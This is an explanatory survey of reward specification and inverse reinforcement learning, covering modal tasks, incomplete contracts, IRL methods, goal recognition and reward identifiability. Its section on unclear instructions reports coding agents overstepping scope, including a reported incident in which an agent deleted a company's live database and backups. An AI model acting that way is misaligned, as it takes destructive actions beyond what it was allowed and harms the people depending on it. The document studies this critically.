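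Other goals concern what a system *could* do. "Always be able to get back to the depot" requires the robot to stay out of any street it couldn't return from, even if it never needs to go back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. They prove that each modal task has an equivalent reward function in any one known environment, but that no single reward function works in all environments unless the task only appears to be modal. In a city the designer knows, for example, a reward function can penalise each street that would trap the robot, but the list is out of date as soon as the council makes another street one-way. This limitation is a problem for safety because "do nothing you can't undo" is a natural way to restrain a system whose objective leaves things out.

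### Memory, and what it costs

The usual reply to these results is that the state contained too little information. If the state also records which side the robot used last, the designer can give a reward of 1 for each pass on the same side as the last. Both consistent policies then receive the maximum reward, and the mixed ones receive less.

This works for every goal that satisfies the first four axioms. As Bowling and colleagues point out, the reward for a step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But such a reward may depend on the entire history. A robot that has made 20 passes, each on one side or the other, has one of more than a million possible histories, and a learner that treats each history as a separate state will hardly ever see the same state twice. Bowling and colleagues add that a system with limited memory and computing power may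 be unable to work out the reward at all, as may an outside observer. Recording the side of a single pass takes little memory, but the designer has to know in advance to record it.

Memory also doesn't help with goals that break independence or continuity. For those, the designer can replace the single reward with several. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a list of rewards that characterises it. Consistency is again a simple example. One reward counts left passes on the bridge and subtracts left passes in the tunnel, a second does the opposite, and neither total may be negative. Ignoring discounting, the two consistent policies are the only deterministic ones that meet this requirement. A robot that tossed a coin every time would also meet it on average, but the theorem doesn't cover random policies.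 Skalse and Abate list training methods for several goals with multiple rewards, for risk-averse goals and for some modal ones. Most of these methods work for only one kind of goal.

This problem also affects anyone trying to infer a system's objective from its behavior. Most methods for learning a reward function from data assume a single Markov reward, and Skalse and Abate note that this assumption is often false. Someone who watched the robot keep left in one town would infer that it is rewarded for keeping left, and would be puzzled when it kept right in the next.

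### Contracts and their gaps

None of these repairs helps with circumstances the designer never thought about. Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance, and *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) describes it as the ideal form of alignment. Nobody could write one, because even thirty yes-or-no facts about a delivery, such as whether it is raining and whether the customer is at home, combine into more than a billion circumstances.

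Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a faulty reward function resembles an incomplete contract, and that contracts between people are usually incomplete, perhaps necessarily so. People still manage because law and custom supplement what the contract says. For example, a courier's contract may require delivery by five o'clock without mentioning playgrounds. A courier who drives through one at break time can't use the missing clause as a defence, because a court will read a duty of care into the job. Most couriers would never consider doing it anyway.

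It is less clear what fills this role for an AI system. A court can make the company that runs the robot pay damages, which gives the company a reason to be careful, but the robot has no such reason unless the company builds one in. A gap in a reward function is also more dangerous than a gap in a contract. A courier still cares about children when the contract doesn't mention them, but a system that optimises strongly may drive whatever its objective omits to the lowest possible level, as the previous section explained. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers try to reproduce in AI the human thinking that links a contract to its context.

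Language models have made this proposal look more practical than it did in 2018, because they have learned from human writing what couriers, clerks and programmers normally take for granted. But a model may learn a norm and still not act on it, so experiments are needed to measure how well models fill the gaps in their instructions.

### What agents do with an unclear instruction

People leave out of an instruction whatever they expect the listener to supply. "Clear out the old test files before the demo" is a reasonable request between colleagues, but it doesn't specify whether to delete the files or archive them, or whether a neighbour's folder counts. Only someone who knows the project can tell which files are old. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) takes the view that an instruction is evidence of what the person wants, and that an agent that treats it as the whole objective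 will sometimes go wrong.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They created 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting an outdated branch of code or undoing a release, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool feature. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the intended action, how precisely it identified the object to act on, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system. The environment and the correct action stayed the same across versions, so any difference in behaviour came from the wording. The agents could act without asking permission. A program compared the system before and after each run and counted the agent as overstepping if it had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required.

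| Agent software and model | Did the job and no more | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

In the remaining runs, the agents mostly stopped at a plan or a trial run. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most successes and the most oversteps because it acted in 83% of its runs, far more than any other set-up. In the runs where the agents acted, the five set-ups overstepped at fairly similar rates, from 55.8% to 67.8%.

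Agents did by far the worst when the instruction was vague about which object it meant. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did the job and no more fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique object to 8.6% when it used a phrase that fitted several, such as "the old one". Part of this drop is expected, since anyone who guesses among several candidates will usually guess wrong, but the agents were at fault for guessing when they could have asked. They did better when the object was clear and the action was not.

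The agents' failure to respond to danger is more worrying. They acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would have been contained and in 64.0% of runs where it would have spread to others and been irreversible. They also asked hardly any more questions in the dangerous runs. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has an obvious question to ask when a target is missing, but not when the stakes are high. A human contractor's duty of care grows with the potential harm, and the agents failed to supply this unwritten term.

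Most of these models were small, and stronger ones may do better. The agent software also matters. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex, its maker's own program, as in OpenCode, possibly because Codex makes asking easier. Vague wording doesn't explain every overstep. When the instruction named a unique object, agents still exceeded the job's proper scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, although most of those instructions were unclear about the action.

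Similar mistakes have happened outside the laboratory. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task in a test environment. Its instruction didn't confine it to that environment, and it deleted the company's live database and backups, disrupting the car-rental firms that depended on them. Requiring a person to approve each action offers less protection than it might seem, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of the requests they receive.

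Training can make a model ask for clarification more often. In a standard test, the agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, it judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases. Some tests measure skill at asking more than the inclination to ask. In *ClarEval* (2026), for example, the agent's standing instructions tell it to ask whenever a coding task is ambiguous and not to guess, a reminder that office workers will rarely add to a hasty request.

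### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers also try to fill the gaps in advance. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. It contains firm rules and a larger set of defaults. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the defaults a "best guess" at what people want when they have not specified it, and compares the Spec to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs later rulings to interpret it. OpenAI argues that even a very capable model needs more guidance than an instruction to be helpful and safe. It says that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but does not determine how to trade one value against another. It expects ambiguity to cause bigger problems as models grow more capable.

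On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI made the change because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The revision also drops much of the old guidance on style.

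The new text, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), describes two opposite ways a model can mishandle a gap in its instructions. A model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret sending it, but it must not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made.

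This approach doesn't make the Spec complete. OpenAI applies it to the Spec's own instructions too, and the values themselves need interpreting. Care, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes following the relevant social and professional norms. The Spec thus relies on the same outside structure that fills the gaps in a contract, and on the model to know and respect that structure.

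Mowshowitz thinks the revision is sound overall but criticises many of its new examples, because their right answers are too obvious to teach a model about hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI now lets users override the principle of controlling side effects, which used to have the highest level of authority, though the change may make little practical difference. That principle covers much of what people leave unsaid when they give an agent a job.

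Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Earlier that month, the company disclosed cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as broader permission than anyone had meant to give.

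## How an observer works back from actions to an objective

A person who had read only the instructions given to OpenAI's agents would have predicted the wrong behaviour. An observer has to infer a system's objective from its actions. The standard method is *inverse planning*, in which the observer considers several possible objectives, works out what a planner would do under each, and checks which predictions fit the system's actions.

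### One parcel, two customers

A delivery robot leaves its depot with a parcel for customer A or customer B, and the observer can't see the label. The observer proceeds in four steps:

1. List the candidate objectives and give each a starting probability. "Deliver to A" and "deliver to B" both start at 0.5.
2. Work out how likely each possible action is under each objective.
3. Watch what the robot does.
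4. Multiply each objective's probability by the likelihood of the observed action under that objective, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.

The second step needs a behavioural model. Under Boltzmann-rationality, a system in state s with objective G picks action a with probability

P(a | s, G) = exp(Q(s, a, G) / T) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b, G) / T).

Here Q(s, a, G) is the expected return, scored by G, of taking action a in s and then acting optimally. The sum runs over every action b the system could take in s. T is the *temperature*, which sets how random the choices are.

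Suppose that T = 1 and that, at each junction, turning left is worth 2 more than turning right if the parcel is for A, and 2 less if it is for B. A robot bound for A then turns left with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.881, and one bound for B does so with probability 0.119. After one left turn, the probability of A is

0.5 × 0.881 / (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.119) = 0.881.

At the next junction the observer repeats the calculation, starting from 0.881 instead of 0.5.

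| Left turns seen | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Each left turn multiplies the odds of A against B by e², or about 7.4, and each right turn divides them by the same amount, so two lefts and a right have the same effect as one left. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If A receives only one parcel in a hundred and B the rest, three left turns raise the probability of A only to 0.80.

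The example can be extended with a third customer, C, who lives further along A's road. The observer now starts with a probability of one in three for each customer. A left turn serves a delivery to C as well as it serves one to A, so after two left turns the probabilities are about 0.495 each for A and C and 0.009 for B. The observer has nearly ruled out B but can't tell A from C. More left turns before A's house won't help, because they are equally likely under both objectives. The observer can distinguish the two only when the robot reaches A's door and either stops or drives on.

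The temperature determines how much the observer can learn from each turn. At a temperature near zero, the robot almost always takes the better action, so one turn is nearly conclusive. At a very high temperature, it chooses almost at random, and its turns carry almost no information. At T = 4, a robot bound for A turns left only 62% of the time, and the observer needs eight left turns in a row to reach the same probability, 0.982, that it reaches after two at T = 1. The formula also makes large mistakes rarer than small ones. At T = 1, the robot picks the worse of two actions nearly half the time if that action is worse by 0.1, but only about once in 22,000 times if it is worse by 10.

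### Three families of method

Observers can rarely start from a list of two or three customers. If a town has 100 streets and the reward on each can take ten values, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible reward functions, and many of them will fit any log of the robot's trips. The main families of IRL methods differ in how they deal with this ambiguity.

The oldest method is *maximum margin*, from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. It assumes that the observed policy is optimal and looks for the reward function that separates it most clearly from the alternatives. In the basic version, the observer calculates the gap in value between the observed action and the next best action in each state, adds up the gaps, and subtracts a penalty for large rewards. Every reward must stay within fixed bounds, because otherwise the observer could widen the gaps without limit by scaling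 the rewards up. Linear programming, a fast, standard optimisation method, then finds the reward function with the highest total.

Maximum margin works less well when the observed system makes mistakes. If the robot turns left at the same junction nine times out of ten, no reward function makes this behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this happens often, because demonstrations are imperfect and the observer's description of the world is incomplete.

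*Bayesian IRL* applies the four steps to the whole space of reward functions. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir argue that behaviour usually contains too little information to identify one reward function, so the observer should infer a probability distribution over all of them. The observer can build background knowledge into the starting probabilities. In a navigation problem, for instance, it makes sense to expect high rewards at a few likely destinations and low rewards in most other places.

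There are too many reward functions to list all 10¹⁰⁰, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes a random walk among them. At each step it picks a neighbouring reward function at random. It moves there if the neighbour is more probable than the current one, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's probability divided by the current one's. In the long run the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its probability, so the reward functions it visits serve as a sample. The slowest step is working out the optimal policy for each new reward function. But a small change in the rewards usually changes the policy little or not at all, so the algorithm starts from the old policy and adjusts it.

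An observer who has to act on such a distribution can average the rewards and plan for the average, which Ramachandran and Amir prove gives the smallest expected loss. They tested their method in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, on one agent that had not finished learning and another that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's method. They also show that when the observed policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method gives the most probable reward function for an observer who expected most rewards to be close to zero. Relying on the most probable function can mislead if the distribution has several peaks, as it does with A and C.

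*Maximum entropy IRL*, from Ziebart and colleagues, assigns probabilities to whole paths. It describes each path by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the average features of the observed trips. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, the most evenly spread, because any other would contain preferences that the data do not support. In a world without chance events, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The algorithm adjusts the weights until its predicted average features match the observed ones.

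This formula resembles Boltzmann's but can give different answers. Suppose three equally good routes lead from the depot to a customer. One leaves by the north gate, and two leave by the south gate and divide later. A robot that follows the Boltzmann formula at each junction chooses each gate half the time, because both lead to equally good routes. It therefore takes the northern route half the time and each southern route a quarter of the time. Under maximum entropy, each route has a probability of one third. If a robot used all three routes equally, an observer who applied the junction-by-junction formula would wrongly conclude that the robot's objective favored the south gate.

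Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the difference to what each model assumes about later choices. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the system may err now, but it values each action as though it will choose perfectly from then on. In the maximum entropy model, the value of an action also reflects the randomness of later choices. Rawat and Rust add that the 2008 method makes systems look fond of risk when their actions have uncertain outcomes, because it counts the randomness of the world as well as that of the choices. Ziebart's later version, based on causal entropy, counts only the randomness of the choices.

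Ziebart and colleagues tested the methods on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose satellite-navigation records covered more than 100,000 miles. They fitted each model to a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their starts and destinations. The maximum entropy predictions shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes that the drivers took. The junction-by-junction model scored 77.3% and a maximum margin method 75.3%. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route, which requires no inference, scored 72.4%, only 6.4 percentage points below the best model.

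IRL has since been used on a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used it on 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, which improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. They also describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues that shows why inferring a reward function can be better than copying behaviour. The experimenters disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained to imitate the demonstrations failed completely, but another learned to crawl using a reward function that the experimenters' method had separated from the physics of the original body.

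### Observers that learn to infer

All three families need someone to write down how the observed system turns objectives into actions. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, instead trained a neural network to learn this from examples. ("Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others.) Their network, ToMnet, was given a few of an agent's past episodes, summarised the agent in a short list of numbers, and predicted what it would do in a new episode. As ToMnet trained on many agents, its weights came to encode what they had in common, which served as a prior, while the list encoded what was distinctive about each agent.

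In one experiment, each agent's goal was to reach one of four coloured objects in a small maze. ToMnet had no access to the rewards, but when the experimenters limited its summary of each agent to two numbers, agents with the same goal had similar summaries. In another version, a fifth of the agents were penalised so heavily for each step that they usually went for the nearest object. One past episode was often enough to distinguish the two kinds. If an agent had made a long detour to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange again from anywhere in the maze. ToMnet predicted that an agent that had taken the nearest object would generally take a nearby one again, whatever the colour.

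A harder test used agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind, some could see a small area but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of them and then predicted the behaviour of 120 others from the same three groups. It inferred which group an agent belonged to without being given labels. It also divided the agents without memory into two clusters that the experimenters had not known about, one that explored by following the left-hand wall and one that followed the right-hand wall.

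ToMnet also learned that an agent acts on what it has seen, even when this leaves it with a false belief. The experimenters sometimes swapped the objects while an agent was looking elsewhere, and the agent carried on as if nothing had moved. An observer who overlooked this could wrongly infer that the agent's preference had changed, as with the robot's old map.

The observer network predicts behaviour but does not output an objective. The experimenters could easily read the agents' objectives from its two-number summaries because the agents differed in little else. For the reinforcement learners, two numbers were too few to predict behaviour well, and the experimenters could interpret longer summaries only after adding a penalty that forced the network to compress them.

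### Language models as goal recognisers

A language model's training text includes a great deal about what people do and why, so the model may be able to infer a goal without special training. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested this on standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and moving packages by lorry. Each model received the rules, the starting position, a list of possible goals and some of a plan's actions, in order but with gaps. It had to give each goal a probability and name the most likely goal, or all of them if several tied for most likely.

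For comparison, Gusmão and colleagues used a conventional program based on *landmarks*, which are actions that any plan for a goal must include. The program scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that have already occurred. In the table, accuracy is the share of problems in which the recogniser returned the true goal, alone or with others. Precision also depends on how many goals it returned, so returning four goals including the right one scores a quarter of a point.

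| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | Accuracy, 50% | Accuracy, all | Precision, 10% | Precision, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% | 39.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% | 27.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% | 14.9% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% | 16.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% | 3.0% | 23.9% |

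GPT-OSS, a small open model from OpenAI, seems to beat the landmark program easily when evidence is scarce, partly because it names about five goals at a time. The landmark program is more precise. GPT-OSS does as well as the landmark program when the whole plan is visible.

GPT-4o's accuracy was almost the same whether it saw a tenth of the actions or all of them. In terms of the four steps, it had starting probabilities but hardly updated them. Its written explanations often contradicted its own scores. For example, it wrote that no goal on the list involved a certain block when several did.

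These results probably understate what language models can do. The models weren't told that the list of actions had gaps, and some rejected the sequence as impossible or gave every goal the same score. They also had to state their scores before their explanations. GPT-OSS generated six to nine times as much text per problem as GPT-5.4, most likely because it reasoned at length before answering, so the difference between their results may partly reflect how much each one reasoned. But generating more text was not enough by itself, since Qwen 3.5 generated more than any other model and often returned no answer. OpenAI has also released stronger models than GPT-5.4 since the test.

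### Opponents and teammates

In games, an observer can use what it infers immediately, so researchers can measure in practice whether inference helps. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, had two agents compete for food on a small map, where each could see only its surroundings. One type of learner had an extra network that predicted where its opponent was heading. The researchers trained this network on finished games, labelling each moment with the food the opponent went on to reach.

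Against the opponent it had trained with, this learner usually scored 95% to 99.9% of what an evenly matched player would get. On a map with scattered food, an ordinary learner scored 77% to 88%. The advantage carried over to an unfamiliar opponent that was also looking for food. It disappeared against an opponent that could see everything and only chased the learner, so it had no hidden destination to infer.

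Petran and Edelkamp also blanked out the predictions after training. On the map with plentiful food, the learner kept its advantage, which means the extra network had helped mainly by making training more stable. Winning more games is therefore weak evidence that a system has inferred its opponent's goal, unless someone also tests the system with the predictions removed.

Methods also differ in what they treat as the opponent's intention. Some predict its next action, which is what matters in rock-paper-scissors, and others predict a future state of the game, which matters more in chess. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that no single choice works best everywhere. Their system predicts the opponent's actions, the opponent's observations, future states and its own future rewards, and learns how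 much weight to give each. It matched or beat earlier methods in games including simple poker and football. But the system learns whatever helps it win, which may be much less than the opponent's objective, just as a poker player can profit from knowing that a rival is about to fold without knowing why.

Cooperation requires similar inferences. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built an agent for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They grouped a pool of simulated partners by how well they worked together and trained a specialist to play with each group. When the agent plays with a new partner, it infers the partner's immediate intentions, such as picking up an onion, and switches to the specialist for the group the partner most resembles. The agent did better than a single generalist trained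 with every partner, which tended to settle on one acceptable style instead of adapting to each partner. The advantage grew with the size of the pool.

### When the observed system is an AI

Taxi drivers are harder to study than robots, partly because nobody can record everything a driver sees and remembers. Russell's original statement of the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem, which Ramachandran and Amir quote, assumes that the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. A robot's logs can show what its cameras picked up and which map it had loaded, so an observer can often tell whether it avoided a lane because of an old map or because of its objective.

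An AI system can also repeat a choice under identical conditions. A thousand copies of a robot, all reset to the same state, give a thousand independent samples of one policy, enough to estimate how often it turns left with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. A human courier sent back to the same junction a thousand times will remember the earlier trips, which may affect the later choices. Bayesian IRL multiplies the probabilities of separate actions, which is valid only if the policy stays fixed. This is a safe assumption for a robot whose software is frozen, but not for one that is still learning or trying things out.

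The observer can also put the system in situations it would not have reached by itself. To distinguish A from C, it can start the robot just beyond A's house. Suppose turning back is worth 2 more than driving on to a robot bound for A, and 2 less to one bound for C. If A and C are the only candidates, a single move then raises the probability of one of them to 0.881. Economists who study people can seldom set up such situations. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can determine rewards up to a constant by watching an agent in two environments whose transition rules differ enough. Choosing good tests is a separate problem, and a test is informative only if the system behaves as it would outside the test.

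A developer can also look inside the system, but Rabinowitz and colleagues point out that someone with a complete description of a network's weights may still struggle to say what patterns the network exploits. People understand one another without examining neurons, and ToMnet likewise ignores its subjects' internals. Researchers who study language models use both internal evidence and behaviour, and some have applied IRL to the models' outputs.

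One disadvantage is that the planner may be unlike anything the observer has seen before. People, by contrast, have a lifetime's experience of how other people pursue goals and what mistakes they make. The wall-following agents followed walls because they had no memory, but an observer who assumed Boltzmann-rationality could easily conclude that they liked being near walls. ToMnet predicted them well because it had trained on others of the same kind. When Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it on simpler agents that moved at random, it predicted the kind it had trained on better than other kinds.

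Language models are especially confusing because they normally choose each word, or piece of a word, by the same exponential formula as a Boltzmann-rational planner, at a temperature the operator can set. But the scores in the formula come from training and need not measure how well each word serves any objective. An observer can therefore know the formula, the temperature and every score exactly and still have no model of how the system pursues its objective.

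## Objectives that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even an observer that has a correct model of the planner and can watch it indefinitely can't tell some objectives apart. The robot's left turns did not show whether its goal was customer A or customer C, but its behaviour at A's door could. Other pairs of reward functions lead to the same choices in every state of an environment, so no behaviour in that environment can distinguish them.

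*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines this ambiguity precisely. Let f be the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, in this case a known planner in a known environment. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). With unlimited data, the observer learns only which group contains the true reward function. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if the answer to the observer's question, such as which route is best, is the same for every reward function in the group.

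### Four changes that leave the best choices alone

The simplest change is *positive scaling*, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number:

R₂ = c × R₁, with c > 0.

All returns grow or shrink together, so an optimal robot chooses as before.

*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The reward for moving from s to the next state s′ by action a becomes

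R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The robot gains γΦ(s′) when it enters state s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later, so the two cancel after discounting. Over a whole journey, only the potential of the starting state is left, and the robot can't change where it starts.

For example, a world might have two states, s and t, a discount rate of 0.9, and a reward function that is zero everywhere. The potential could be 0 at s and 10 at t.

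| Move | γΦ(next) − Φ(present) | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in s | 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 0 |
| s to t | 0.9 × 10 − 0 | 9 |
| Stay in t | 0.9 × 10 − 10 | −1 |
| t to s | 0.9 × 0 − 10 | −10 |

The rewards in the last column give the robot no reason to prefer one course of action over another, although they seem to show that it values entering t. If it goes from s to t and stays there, it earns 9 and then loses 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 9. If it goes to t and comes straight back, it earns 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Every course of action from s is worth 0, and every course from t is worth −10. Adding any multiple of these rewards to any other reward function for this world would therefore leave the robot's behaviour unchanged.

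*Redistribution over next states* changes the rewards for the different outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same:

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)],

where S′ is the next state, drawn according to the transition rule. In the lane, the delivery robot's rewards of 10 for reaching the door and 0 for being blocked average 0.8 × 10 = 8. A reward of 7.5 for reaching the door and 10 for being blocked also averages 8, since 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 8. The lane is worth exactly as much as before and the robot behaves exactly as before, although it now earns more for meeting the van than for reaching the customer.

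An *optimality-preserving* change keeps only the information about which actions are best. To make one, choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, and then choose rewards such that

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal under R₁ and only for those. Ψ(s) is then the value of state s under the new rewards. Actions that were not optimal must fall short, but it makes no difference by how much. If the robot always takes the lane, the ring road could be worth 8.1 or −1,000. The other three changes are all special cases of this one.

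### What different data reveal

Skalse and colleagues show that an observer who watches an optimal system can recover its reward function only up to changes that preserve which actions are optimal. Even this result assumes that the system sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best. Without that assumption, a constant reward function would explain any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal.

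The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational system, or of one that maximises causal entropy, reveals more about its rewards, leaving only potential shaping and redistribution undetermined. An observer can infer the scale of the rewards because larger rewards make the robot's choices more consistent. The observer must know the temperature to do this, since doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves the behaviour unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual convention of setting the temperature to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

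Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much is missing when each reward depends only on the state and the action. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 100 are the values of the states, and the observer can choose them freely. For a causal-entropy planner with temperature T, any choice of values v gives a reward function that produces the observed policy π:

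R(s, a) = T log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states, and P is the transition rule. Behaviour reflects immediate rewards and expectations about the future together, and the observer cannot separate them. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods in effect make v constant, which amounts to assuming the system is short-sighted.

Observers can also use comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two trajectories. Developers often collect comparisons from people to train a system, but an observer could also ask an AI system to make them. In the table, "noisy" means that the choices follow the Boltzmann formula at a known temperature. The table leaves out rewards for steps that never occur.

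| Unlimited data | What stays hidden |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Everything except which actions are best in each state |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Scale, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
| Noisy comparisons of whole journeys | Potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential |
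| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Nothing |

Short stretches of behaviour reveal potential shaping because they can end before the added rewards cancel out. In the two-state world, every journey from s is worth 0, but the single step from s to t is worth 9. A noisy judge who compares that step with nothing happening will nearly always pick the step.

### Why mistakes are informative

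It seems odd that noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones. The reason is that a perfect chooser shows only which option is better, while the mistakes of a Boltzmann-rational chooser also show by how much. At the depot, the lane is worth 8.78 and the ring road 8.10. An optimal robot takes the lane every time, and would do the same if the lead were 68 instead of 0.68. A Boltzmann-rational robot with a temperature of 1 takes the lane on 66.4% of trips, and the observer can work back from that figure to the lead:

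ln(0.664 / 0.336) = 0.68.

The same calculation recovers a reward from noisy comparisons. If a judge prefers a single step to nothing with probability P, the reward for that step is T ln(P / (1 − P)).

This depends on the exact form of the noise. A robot that took a wrong turning on one trip in twenty, regardless of the stakes, would reveal nothing about how strong its preferences were. It also takes a lot of data. After 1,000 trips the observer could estimate the lead of 0.68 with a standard error of about 0.07. But with a lead of 10 the robot would hardly ever take the ring road, so from most logs the observer could tell only that the lead was large.

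The ranking of the sources can change when data are limited. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, treating each as free of error. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, because each one shows a choice among many alternatives, whereas a comparison covers a single pair. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops.

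### The case for not worrying

For many purposes, it doesn't matter which member of the group the observer picks. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that all the reward functions consistent with a Boltzmann-rational system's behaviour rank every policy in the same order, provided the environment and the discount rate stay the same. The observer can therefore train a new system on any of them and get a policy that is just as good by the original system's standards.

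If every v(s) in the formula from Cao and colleagues is 0 and the temperature is 1, the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the system takes it. This reward is a graded version of the objective "do whatever a bottle cap does", and it explains just as little about what the system is after. Yet *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. At the depot, the logarithms are −0.41 for the lane and −1.09 for the ring road, and the difference is again 0.68. Van der Laan and colleagues use this result to compare policies and compute confidence intervals without determining the reward function.

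Optimal behaviour is enough to find an optimal policy, but except in the very simplest environment it doesn't determine how the suboptimal policies rank, and training usually ends at a suboptimal policy. When outcomes depend on chance, error-free comparisons between outcomes may not be enough to find the best policy. For example, an observer may know that a robot prefers a large tip to a small one and a small one to none, but these preferences don't determine whether it would give up a guaranteed small tip for a 50% chance of a large one.

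This defence works best where an inferred objective is least useful. An observer with unlimited data from one environment already knows what the system does there and can predict or copy it without a reward function. The inferred objective does help to judge policies that the system never follows, but people mainly want one to predict behaviour when conditions change. Cao and colleagues connect this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy.

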